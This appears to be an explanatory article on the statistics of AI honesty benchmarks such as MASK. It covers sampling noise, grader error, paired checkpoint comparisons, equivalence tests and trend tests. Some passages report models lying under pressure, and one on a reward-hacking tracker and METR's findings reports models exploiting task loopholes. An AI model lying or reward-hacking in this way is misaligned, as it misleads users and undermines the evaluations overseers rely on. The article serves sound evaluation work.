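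For an honesty test, the benefit of repeated answers depends on how often a model's answers switch between lying and not lying in the same scenario. The ten-run results from Ren and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of lying varies between scenarios according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0% and 100%), only one such curve fits both its single-run lie rate of 26.6% and its ten-run rate of 42.1%. Under that curve, about 27% of the variance is response noise. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose lie rate went from 13.1% to 35.8%, the same method gives more than half. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, because a single grading mistake in ten runs is enough for an honest scenario to be counted as a lie.

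On these figures, running 500 scenarios ten times each would reduce the standard error of Claude's score from 2.0 points to 1.7. Running 5,000 different scenarios once each would reduce it to 0.6 with about the same amount of computing.

The next table shows the same comparison for a fixed total of 1,000 responses, using the earlier model with a score of 85%, a V of 0.1025 and an R of 0.025.

| Scenarios × runs | SE for this list alone | SE for all scenarios of this kind | Effective sample size |
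|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1,000 |
| 500 × 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 554 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 121 |
| 25 × 40 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 31 |

Treating the 1,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points in every row. That is too large for scores on this list of scenarios alone and, except in the first row, too small for scenarios in general. Miller warns against this kind of pooling. The design effect leads to the same result. With a group size of K and a correlation between runs of V/(V + R), which is 0.80 here, 1,000 responses in groups of 40 carry about as much information as 31 independent ones.

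When scenarios are run repeatedly, the variance of the scenario averages overestimates V, because each average still contains some response noise. A tester therefore has to estimate R from the spread of the runs within each scenario and subtract R/K from the variance of the averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from a comparison of two models on a mathematics test, with five answers per question. Omitting the correction made the estimate of question noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

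Wang mainly set out to measure how large the two kinds of noise are in practice. The paper uses millions of question-by-question results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments, and separates the two kinds for every pair of models with similar scores. Each model answered each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 about 1,000 times, and the noise from the models' own randomness was about twice the noise from the choice of problems. The models' randomness was also the larger source in most of the other tests. The total noise was highly predictable from a model's accuracy.

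These results are about differences between two models that answer the same questions. Similar models find the same questions hard, so much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels in the difference between their scores, but it remains in a single model's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the website that accompanies the paper, gives figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. A single model's score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the choice of problems alone accounts for 1.8. The difference between two models has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the choice of problems accounts for only 0.22. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the noise in a comparison much more than the noise in one model's score.

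It is unclear how far this applies to honesty tests, because all of Wang's data come from tests with correct and incorrect answers, and Wang says the findings still need testing on other kinds. The weak spots of two checkpoints of one model might overlap as much as the hard problems of two separate models do, but honesty training could also remove some weak spots and create others. Wang also did not correct for groups of related questions, which SWE-bench contains, so the published standard errors may be too small.

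Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) to reduce response noise, because this can change the score and can also turn response noise into scenario noise. Suppose a model lies 30% of the time in every scenario, so its honesty score is 70%. If its most likely response is always the honest one, then at a temperature of zero it scores 100%, and the test no longer detects the lying it was meant to measure. On CRUXEval, the code-understanding test, Wang found that randomness in the answers caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2, with about the same total noise at both.

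### Many runs of 25 scenarios

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without really completing it. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%.

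Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reported the same figures under a headline about honesty. Reward hacking and lying overlap but are different. A model can rewrite the tests that check its code and openly report doing so, and it can lie about a task it completed properly. Even as a measure of reward hacking, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less certain than it looks.

A rate of 0.8% can't come from one run of each of the 25 scenarios, since one incident in 25 runs is 4%. Neither news report gives the number of runs, but the percentages narrow it down. If every scenario had the same number of runs and the rate is incidents divided by total runs, a rate of 4.1% requires at least 27 runs per scenario, or 675 in total.

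Suppose each scenario was run 40 times, for 1,000 runs in all. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error is 0.6 points for the 4.1% rate and 0.3 points for the 0.8% rate. The gap of 3.3 points is then nearly five times its standard error, which would normally be enough to conclude that the rates differ.

Whether the small standard error is correct depends on how the incidents are spread across scenarios. If a model reward-hacks in about 4% of its runs in every scenario, V is close to zero and the small standard error is correct. But a model that always reward-hacks in one scenario and almost never in the other 24 also has a rate of about 4%. For that model, the standard error for scenarios of this kind is about 3.9 points, more than six times as large. Another 25 scenarios might include none in which the model always reward-hacks, or three. The Wilson interval for one scenario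 in 25 runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, which includes GPT-6.2 Astra's rate.

Some evidence suggests that reward hacking is concentrated in certain tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. Whether a test includes such a task can affect the result more than the number of runs does.

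Each model's 25 per-scenario rates would show which pattern applies. Without them, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the two Claude models may be real on these 25 scenarios but weak evidence of a lead on another 25. The 59-point gap between the Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is stronger evidence, because its standard error would be only about 10 points even if every per-scenario rate were 0% or 100%.

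### When the grader is wrong

More scenarios reduce both kinds of sampling noise, but they do nothing about a grader that makes mistakes. A grader can miss a lie, or record a lie where there was none. Its sensitivity is the share of real lies that it marks as lies, and its specificity is the share of all other responses that it correctly leaves unmarked. If q is the true lie rate, then

observed lie rate = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity).

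Take a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a model whose lie rate falls from 10% to 5% between two checkpoints. The observed rates are

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5% and

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%.

The model now lies half as often, but the observed rate has dropped by less than a third. The true rate fell by 5 percentage points and the observed rate by 4.25. Grader errors shrink any difference by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. As long as the error rates stay constant and the grader is better than guessing, these errors cannot reverse the direction of a change, but they do make it harder to detect. With two independent sets of 500 scenarios, the fall would be 3.0 standard errors with a perfect grader and 2.1 with this one.

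Specificity matters most for models that rarely lie. With the same grader, a model that never lies has an observed lie rate of 5%, and one that lies 1% of the time has an observed rate of 5.85%. About 85% of the second model's recorded lies are honest responses that the grader misclassified.

Solving the equation for q gives a correction:

q = (observed lie rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

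For the first checkpoint, the formula gives (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10%, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. It sometimes gives impossible values. An observed rate of 4% would give a corrected lie rate of −1.2%, which means that chance lowered the observed rate or that the grader's specificity on this model is higher than 95%.

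The correction also needs values for sensitivity and specificity, which someone has to estimate by labelling responses by hand, and these estimates have noise of their own. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

[o(1 − o)/n + q² × Var(sensitivity) + (1 − q)² × Var(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

where o is the observed rate. Suppose people label 50 real lies and 100 other responses, and find the values of 90% and 95%. With 500 scenarios and an observed rate of 13.5%, the corrected lie rate is 10% ± 5.8 points. If one knew the grader's error rates exactly, it would be ± 3.5. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the 100 responses without a lie, because the estimate of specificity applies to nine tenths of the scenarios. Beyond this point, labelling more of those responses improves the result faster than adding scenarios does.

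Grader errors affect a comparison of two checkpoints less than they affect a single checkpoint's score. If both checkpoints have the same specificity, subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels it in the numerator, leaving only the shrinkage factor.

### What 86.4% agreement means

Ren and colleagues checked MASK's automatic grader on 150 examples drawn from all of their models and scenario types. They did each of the grader's steps by hand and worked out verdicts from their own labels, which matched the automatic verdicts in 86.4% of cases.

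The paper gives no interval for the 86.4% agreement rate. With 150 examples, the Wilson interval is 80.0% to 91.0%, so the grader may be wrong in anywhere from one in eleven cases to one in five. This interval is approximate because no whole number of agreements out of 150 gives 86.4%. The calculation may have excluded some examples or weighted them.

A bigger difficulty is that the agreement rate doesn't distinguish missed lies from honest responses marked as lies, which shift the observed lie rate in opposite directions. Suppose the true lie rate is 40% and the grader is wrong about 13.6% of the responses. If all its mistakes are missed lies, the observed rate is 26.4%. If all are honest responses marked as lies, the observed rate is 53.6%. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the observed rate is correct. If the grader were also wrong about 13.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses,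 the model's observed lie rate of 26.6% would be compatible with any true rate from 13.0% to 40.2%.

MASK's design gives some reason to expect missed lies. For a yes-or-no proposition, the grader reads one response given under pressure and five given without it. Misreading the response given under pressure can make the grader report a lie that didn't happen or miss one that did. Misreading one of the other five will usually make the model's answers look inconsistent, so the scenario is labeled "no belief" and can't count as a lie. If the grader misread 2% of the responses given without pressure, it would discard nearly 10% of the scenarios in which the model had a consistent belief.

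Ren and colleagues also ran a second check without human labels. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they took it out of its role and asked, in effect, whether what it had said was true. Excluding evasions, its answers matched the pipeline's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, which suggests that the pipeline mostly detects what it is supposed to. This match rate isn't an independent measure of the pipeline's error rate, because the model sometimes stays in its role when asked, and a mismatch then isn't a grading error.

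The 86.4% also doesn't carry over to newer models, because the examples came from models that often lied. The best models on the Scale Labs leaderboard have only about 4% of scenarios marked as lies, so at most about 4% of their scenarios can be wrongly marked as lies. The number of lies the grader misses in their responses is unknown. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compared a language-model judge with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. This suggests looking for missed lies in the ambiguous cases, which for an honesty grader are hedges, half-truths and careful omissions. A model that rarely tells a plain lie may produce a larger share of these.

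### Errors that change from one checkpoint to the next

The grader's error rates, held constant so far, depend on the responses it reads, so they can change as training changes a model's style. Suppose a model's true lie rate stays at 10% over four checkpoints while its responses become more hedged and better organised. The grader's sensitivity falls because hedged lies are harder to catch, and its specificity rises because it wrongly flags fewer of the clearer honest responses.

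| Checkpoint | True lie rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed lie rate | Observed honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 95% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 85% | 96% | 12.1% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% | 97% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 70% | 98% | 8.8% | 91.2% |

The honesty score climbs by almost five points without any change in how often the model lies. A larger test would make this false trend look more convincing. Correcting all four rates with the error rates from the first checkpoint would exaggerate it, making the lie rate appear to fall from 10% to 4.5%. The risk is greatest when a developer uses the grader's verdicts in training, because this rewards the model for lies the grader misses as much as for honesty. Changing the grader or the grading rule between two releases can produce a similar jump, even if the responses stay the same.

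Testers can correct for grader errors by having people label some responses from every checkpoint, preferably without knowing which checkpoint each response came from. For each checkpoint, the tester subtracts the human lie rate from the grader's lie rate on the labelled responses, then subtracts that difference from the grader's lie rate on the full set. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and it doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

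If the grader and the labellers disagree on 10% of responses, measuring the average difference between them to within two points takes about 960 labels per checkpoint. With 150 labels and a disagreement rate like MASK's, the margin of error is nearly six points. MASK's own 150 examples were spread over about 30 models, and around five examples per model is far too few to correct any one model's score.

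When lies are rare, a tester can save much of this work by choosing which responses to label. Suppose the grader marks 45 lies in 500 scenarios. People can read all 45 in an afternoon and remove the false alarms. They can then read a random 150 of the other 455 to look for missed lies. If they find none, the one-sided 95% upper limit on missed lies is about 2% of the unmarked responses, or nine lies, which could add nearly two points to the lie rate.

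## Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose a model scores 84% on 500 scenarios and a later checkpoint scores 87%. If the two checkpoints ran on separate scenarios, the standard error of the three-point gain comes from adding the two variances, as before. If both ran on the same 500, that method overstates the noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether speed optimizations have damaged a model, warns against this mistake and recommends comparing the results item by item.

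### Why using the same scenarios reduces noise

Much of the scenario noise cancels when both checkpoints face the same scenarios, because a set with many hard ones lowers both scores. Let A and B be the verdicts on the old and new checkpoints in the same scenario, counted as 1 or 0 as before. Then

squared standard error of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The covariance is positive if the two checkpoints tend to lie in the same scenarios. If they are tested on separate sets of scenarios, the covariance is zero and the unpaired formula applies. Miller shows that the covariance comes entirely from scenario noise. Response noise doesn't cancel, because random variation in one checkpoint's responses is independent of the other's.

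The covariance is probably large for two checkpoints of one model. Gu and colleagues found strong correlations on their code-understanding test between models of different sizes from the same family, and between base models and their fine-tuned versions. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Randomness in the answers contributed about six times as much to the standard error of the difference as the choice of problems did. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison with one answer per problem, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each run.

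### A worked example

To make a paired comparison, the developer needs the two scores and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

| | New checkpoint: no lie | New checkpoint: lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint: no lie | 395 | 25 | 420 |
| Old checkpoint: lie | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 435 | 65 | 500 |

The new checkpoint improved in 40 scenarios and got worse in 25, a net gain of 15, or 3 points. Neither checkpoint lied in 79% of the scenarios. If their verdicts were unrelated, this would have happened in 84% × 87%, or 73.1%. The excess of 0.059 is the covariance, and the variance of the difference is

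0.134 + 0.113 − 2 × 0.059 = 0.129.

A quicker calculation gives the same number. The difference in each scenario is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is the share of changed verdicts minus the square of the gain, or 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.129. The standard error is √(0.129/500), or 1.61 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 points. Treating the scores as independent would have given a half-width of 4.4 points instead of 3.2. If the developer had tested each checkpoint on a separate set of scenarios, each set would have needed about 960 scenarios to match the precision of the paired comparison.

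McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 65 scenarios in which the verdict changed. If the two checkpoints are equally honest, each change is as likely to be an improvement as a decline, so the 65 changes behave like coin tosses. The number of improvements minus the number of declines then has a standard deviation of √65, and

(40 − 25) / √65 = 1.86.

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction. Here it is 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 435 unchanged verdicts don't affect the p-value, since they favour neither checkpoint, but they make the gain smaller in percentage points. The same net improvement of 15 scenarios would be only 0.3 points in a test of 5,000.

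The p-value also depends slightly on the version of the test. An exact calculation with binomial probabilities gives 0.082, and the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.064. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) concludes that the ordinary and mid-p versions are both better than the exact one, which is too cautious. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the ordinary version by default and mid-p when fewer than 20 results change, which is a reasonable rule for honesty benchmarks too.

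Small differences between the p-values from different tests matter only to someone who treats 5% as a strict cutoff. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, in which two models scored 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The ordinary McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054.

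A developer who only wants to know whether honesty has fallen can use a one-sided test, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* does for accuracy. The developer has to choose the test before seeing the results. In the worked example, a one-sided test for improvement would halve the p-value to 0.031, so switching to it after seeing the scores could let a developer report a statistically significant gain from the same data.

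Outside readers usually can't do any of this, because developers publish scores but not the verdicts on individual scenarios. Wang's rule of thumb for them is that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For a score of 84% on 500 scenarios, that is 1.64 points, close to the 1.61 calculated above. Like Wang's other findings, the rule may not hold for honesty tests.

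### When the two tests have different lengths

Developers often enlarge a benchmark between checkpoints. Suppose the old checkpoint was tested on 200 scenarios and the new one on those 200 plus 300 more. The developer can compare the two checkpoints on the 200 shared scenarios or compare their full scores.

If an old checkpoint scores 84% on 200 scenarios and a new one scores 87% on those 200 plus 300 more, the unpaired formula gives the difference a 95% half-width of 5.9 points. Comparing the checkpoints on only the 200 shared scenarios reduces this to 5.0 points if 13% of verdicts change. Leaving out the 300 new results therefore makes the comparison more precise, and it also removes any effect of the new scenarios being harder. Running the old checkpoint on the other 300 scenarios would be better still, if the developer still has that checkpoint.

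Pairing helps less when the checkpoints share few scenarios. If each checkpoint was tested on 500 scenarios but only 100 were the same, a paired comparison on those 100 would have a half-width of 7.1 points, against 4.4 for an unpaired comparison using all the results. An exact calculation would use all the results and subtract a covariance term for the shared scenarios, but with only 100 shared, this would reduce the 4.4-point half-width by only about 0.2 points.

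If no scenarios are shared, only the unpaired comparison is possible. Miller notes that anyone can make it from two published scores and their standard errors, provided the scenarios are random subsets of the same pool. MASK's public and held-out sets come close to meeting this condition. According to Scale Labs, they have matching categories and came from the same collection process and group of annotators. Scores of 84% on the 1,000 public scenarios and 87% on the 500 held-out ones would differ by 3 ± 3.7 points. But if a developer had trained the model on the public scenarios, the public score could be too high, and the interval doesn't account for this.

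### The overlap rule on the MASK leaderboard

Scale Labs ranks each model by counting how many others are significantly better and adding one. It treats one model as significantly better than another only if the lower end of the first model's 95% interval is above the upper end of the second's.

Requiring that two checkpoints' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is a much stricter test than the 95% suggests. If both scores have a standard error of s, their intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 1.96s + 1.96s, or 3.92s. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 × s, so the gap has to exceed 3.92/√2, or 2.77, standard errors of the difference. Chance alone produces a gap that large only about 0.6% of the time. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on comparing measures of ecological diversity, found nearly the same rate by simulation. In 10,000 pairs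 of samples from identical populations, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.46% of the time. Using 84% intervals came closest to matching a test at the 5% significance level.

The rule therefore produces ties between models that an ordinary test would separate. The top model on the leaderboard scores 96.28% ± 0.41, and another in joint first place scores 94.20% ± 1.79. Their intervals overlap by about a tenth of a point, but an unpaired test based on those intervals gives a p-value of about 0.03. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

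The rule's strictness also varies from pair to pair, and it comes closer to an ordinary 5% test when one interval is much narrower than the other. A wide interval can improve a model's rank, because fewer models have intervals entirely above it. Claude Opus 4 (Thinking), at 87.87% ± 3.76, ranks fifth, while a model with 89.67% ± 0.76 ranks seventh.

The analysis above takes the published intervals at face value. If they cover only response noise, as their uneven widths suggest, the overlap rule could also be too lenient, calling differences significant that would not hold on other scenarios. For example, it counts a model at 87.13% ± 1.03 as significantly better than one at 85.40% ± 0.50 because their intervals don't overlap. The gap is 1.7 points, but a paired comparison with one run per scenario and 13% changed verdicts would need a gap of about 3.2 points for significance. Averaging several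 runs would lower that threshold by an amount that depends on the individual verdicts. Since every model faces the same 500 scenarios, Scale Labs could replace the overlap rule with paired tests.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Testers commonly aim for 80%. The number of scenarios this requires follows from two distances on the bell curve. To be significant, the measured gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The measured gain varies around the true gain, and 80% of the time it is higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it. So the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With g for the true gain and c for the share of verdicts that change,

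g = 2.80 × √((c − g²)/n),

and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (c − g²) / g².

The table gives the results of this formula for two values of c. The last column shows what the developer would need with separate scenarios and an old score of 84%.

| True gain | Paired, 6% of verdicts change | Paired, 13% change | Separate sets, per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 180 | 400 | 730 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,130 | 2,160 |
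| 1 point | 4,700 | 10,200 | 20,600 |

The worked example had 500 scenarios, fewer than half of the 1,130 needed to reliably detect a three-point gain. Even if the new checkpoint is three points better, a 500-scenario test would show a significant difference only about 46% of the time. A test using all 1,500 MASK scenarios could reliably detect a gain of about 2.6 points.

Small tests also inflate the differences that reach significance. If the two checkpoints get different verdicts on 13% of 500 scenarios, a measured gain must be at least 3.2 points to be significant. If the true gain is one point, any significant gain measured will be more than three times that size.

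The share of changed verdicts, c, matters as much as the number of scenarios. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares several additions to a system that answers questions about videos. One kind changed only 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers, and a 3.0-point gain from it was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another kind that changed more answers. A developer can roughly estimate c beforehand by running the old checkpoint twice. Going by the earlier estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response noise, about 10% of its verdicts on MASK would differ between two runs. Averaging repeated runs reduces this part of the noise. Miller calculates that, with 198 questions in an example, using ten answers per question instead of one would cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

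Very small tests can produce few significant results. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, works through a paired comparison on 60 tasks. If every changed result is an improvement, five changes give an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Significance therefore requires at least six improvements, a gain of ten percentage points. A change that truly improved 5% of tasks would produce at least six improvements only 7.9% of the time. Raising that probability to 80% would take 157 tasks. This is far fewer than the 400 in the table because the calculation assumes that no task gets worse.

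Kotawala applied the same requirement to public leaderboards of capability benchmarks. Across 40 pairs of models, a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. But on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small to detect with 80% power. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups of related questions, six of the gaps were too small.

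Kotawala also found that three of the five common sample-size calculators checked can lead users to test too few questions. These tools give a sample size for unpaired tests, which users may be tempted to multiply by one minus the correlation between the models' results. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 questions, half of the 1,028 needed.

### Showing that honesty did not change

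A developer may want to show that a checkpoint is no less honest than the last one, for example after training it to write better code. A p-value above 0.05 can't show this, since a small enough test would give one for almost any change. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies how an AI system's stored memories drift when it switches models, reports a pilot that found no significant effect on one measure in 172 cases. The smallest effect the pilot could reliably detect was three to four times the one it observed, so the paper concludes that the effect could be absent or too small for the pilot to find.

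In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some margin, not that it is zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies the standard method to claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. The method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out a decline or an improvement larger than the margin. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

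In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. It extends past the ±3-point margin, so the developer can't claim equivalence. The earlier test didn't show a difference at the 5% level either, so the 500 scenarios are too few to establish either a difference or equivalence. If the same 65 changes had been 33 improvements and 32 declines, the interval would run from −2.5 to 2.9 points, and the developer could claim equivalence within three points.

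The number of scenarios an equivalence test needs depends on the margin M. If the true difference is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction, so 80% power leaves a 10% risk on each side. This replaces 0.84 with 1.28, and

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × c / M².

If 13% of verdicts change between two checkpoints, showing that their scores are equivalent within three points takes about 1,240 scenarios. A two-point margin takes about 2,780, and a one-point margin about 11,100. The test needs more scenarios if there is a small true difference. Singh uses 0.84 for the power term in the sample-size formula, which gives only about 60% power when the true difference is zero. In one example, Singh compares two compressed versions of a model that scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, although 17.7% of the individual results differed. Singh calculates that showing equivalence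 within two points would take 2,730 problems, but 80% power would require about 3,780.

The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could set it just outside the interval. None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited stated a margin in advance. For honesty scores, the margin should also depend on the lie rate. A two-point margin is an eighth of a 16% lie rate, but it would allow a 2% lie rate to double. If an improvement would be welcome, the developer needs only the lower of the two limits. In the worked example, the lower end of the 90% interval is above zero, which is good evidence against any decline on scenarios of this kind.

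Two checkpoints with similar scores can differ on many individual items. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had answered different items correctly. A checkpoint with 33 improvements and 32 declines has nearly the same honesty score as its predecessor, but it lies in 32 scenarios where the old one didn't. A developer can read those 32 responses to look for a common feature, such as a type of pressure under which the new training made lying more likely.

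## Reading a series of checkpoints

Suppose a model's true honesty score stays at 85% throughout training. Its developer saves ten checkpoints and tests each one on a fresh set of 200 scenarios. An invented but typical score series looks like this:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score (%) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

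The apparent changes in honesty from the third checkpoint onward are all sampling noise, since each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. On a chart, honesty would seem to climb from the third checkpoint to the sixth, drop sharply by the eighth and then partly recover.

Steady rises are common in pure noise. If the model is unchanging and there are no ties, three scores are equally likely to come in any of six orders, one of which is a steady rise. The chance of a steady rise is therefore one in six for three scores and one in 24 for four. These odds apply only to scores picked out in advance. In a series of ten scores, the chance that at least one set of three consecutive scores rises steadily is about 77%. For four consecutive scores, it is about 23%. If steady falls count too, the chance of at least one run of three is more than 97%, because only a series that changes direction at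 every step avoids one.

Recoveries are also common. After a fall, the next score is higher two times out of three, because only one of the three orders that begin with a fall continues downward. A rise is more likely the lower the score has fallen. A developer who sees the low score at checkpoint 8 might change the training data, and the rise at checkpoint 9 would then look like proof that the change worked.

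With ten independent scores, the expected gap between the best and the worst is 3.08 standard errors, or 7.8 points here. The best score is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 3.9 points, above the true value. Both figures grow slowly with the number of scores, reaching 9.4 and 4.7 points with 20 checkpoints.

### Using one set of scenarios for the whole series

If all ten checkpoints are tested on the same 200 scenarios, much of the scenario noise cancels, as in a paired comparison of two. All the scores may still be too high or too low together, but only verdicts that change between checkpoints create gaps between their scores. If two equally honest checkpoints get different verdicts on a share c of the n scenarios, the paired difference has a variance of c/n. Each score contributes half of that variance, so its standard error relative to the rest of the series is √(c/(2n)).

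| Scenarios for the ten checkpoints | Standard error | Expected gap, best to worst | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh 200 for each | 2.5 points | 7.8 points | 3.9 points |
| The same 200, 13% of verdicts differ between two checkpoints | 1.8 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| The same 200, 5% differ | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The 5% row corresponds to the 85% model described earlier. Its response noise R was 0.025, so two runs of that model give different verdicts in 2R, or 5%, of the scenarios. The 13% row uses the share of verdicts that changed in the worked comparison of two checkpoints.

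Testing every checkpoint on the same scenarios makes the fluctuations smaller, but steady rises remain just as frequent. Whether three scores rise steadily depends only on their order, so even if the model's underlying honesty is constant and its scores fluctuate by only half a point, there is still a one-in-six chance that the scores rise across any three chosen checkpoints. A chart with a narrow vertical axis can make this small rise look as dramatic as a larger one.

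### Testing for any difference and for a trend

A developer can ask whether the checkpoints differ at all, or whether their scores move steadily in one direction. These questions need different tests.

With separate scenarios, the test for any difference compares the spread of the scores with the spread that sampling noise would produce. For k checkpoints with scores s₁ to sₖ and an average score s̄,

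χ² = Σ (sⱼ − s̄)² / [s̄(1 − s̄)/n].

If the true scores are all equal, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is k − 1. The invented series gives 6.7 (p = 0.67), which is below the mean of 9 and far below the 5% threshold of 16.9.

When all checkpoints share the same scenarios, the right version is Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two checkpoints. Let Gⱼ be the number of scenarios in which checkpoint j does not lie, Ḡ the average of these counts, and Lᵢ the number of checkpoints that do not lie in scenario i. Then

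Q = k(k − 1) × Σ (Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / Σ Lᵢ(k − Lᵢ).

The product Lᵢ(k − Lᵢ) counts the pairs of checkpoints with different verdicts in scenario i. It is zero when every checkpoint lies or none does, so those scenarios don't affect Q, just as unchanged verdicts don't affect McNemar's statistic. With two checkpoints, Q is the square of McNemar's statistic. With more than two, it has the same chi-square threshold as the test for separate scenarios.

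Suppose the ten invented scores came from one shared set. If 13% of verdicts differ between an average pair of checkpoints, Q is 13.1 and the p-value is 0.16. If only 5% differ, Q is 34 and the p-value is about 0.0001, so the model almost certainly changed. The chart is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the differences between them are noise. A developer who publishes a score series should also publish the individual verdicts, or at least Q.

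To test for a trend, one fits a straight line through the scores. Number the checkpoints x = 1 to 10 and let σ be the standard error of one score. The standard error of the slope is σ/√Σ(x − x̄)², and the sum is 82.5. The total rise covers nine steps, so

standard error of the total rise = 9σ/√82.5 = 0.99σ,

or 2.5 points for σ = 2.5. A fitted rise of about 4.9 points is therefore significant at the 5% level. Comparing only the first and last scores requires a gap of 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 7.0 points, because that comparison ignores the eight scores between them. To detect a true rise 80% of the time, it has to be about 7.0 points with the line and 10.0 with the two ends. The line fitted to the invented series falls by half a point in total.

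The trend test detects a steady change more often than the chi-square test does, because it checks for only that pattern rather than for any difference. If the true score rises evenly by seven points, the trend test detects the change 80% of the time and the chi-square test about 44%. A developer who cares only about the total change and hasn't yet tested the checkpoints can detect smaller changes by testing just the first and last on 1,000 scenarios each. This again takes 2,000 responses in total, and an observed gap of 3.1 points is enough to be statistically significant. However, it doesn't show how the score changed in between.

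When all the checkpoints share the same scenarios, the simplest trend test fits a line to each scenario's ten verdicts, counted as 1 or 0, and averages the 200 slopes. This average equals the slope of the line fitted to the ten scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by √200. Unlike Cochran's Q, this test allows for neighbouring checkpoints resembling each other more than distant ones. If 13% of verdicts differ between any two checkpoints, a total rise of 3.5 points would be significant.

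### Comparing every pair

Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs. If the model's honesty does not change between checkpoints and a developer tests every pair at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A report that checkpoint 6 is significantly more honest than checkpoint 8 is weak evidence of a real difference if the developer found that pair by searching for the largest gap.

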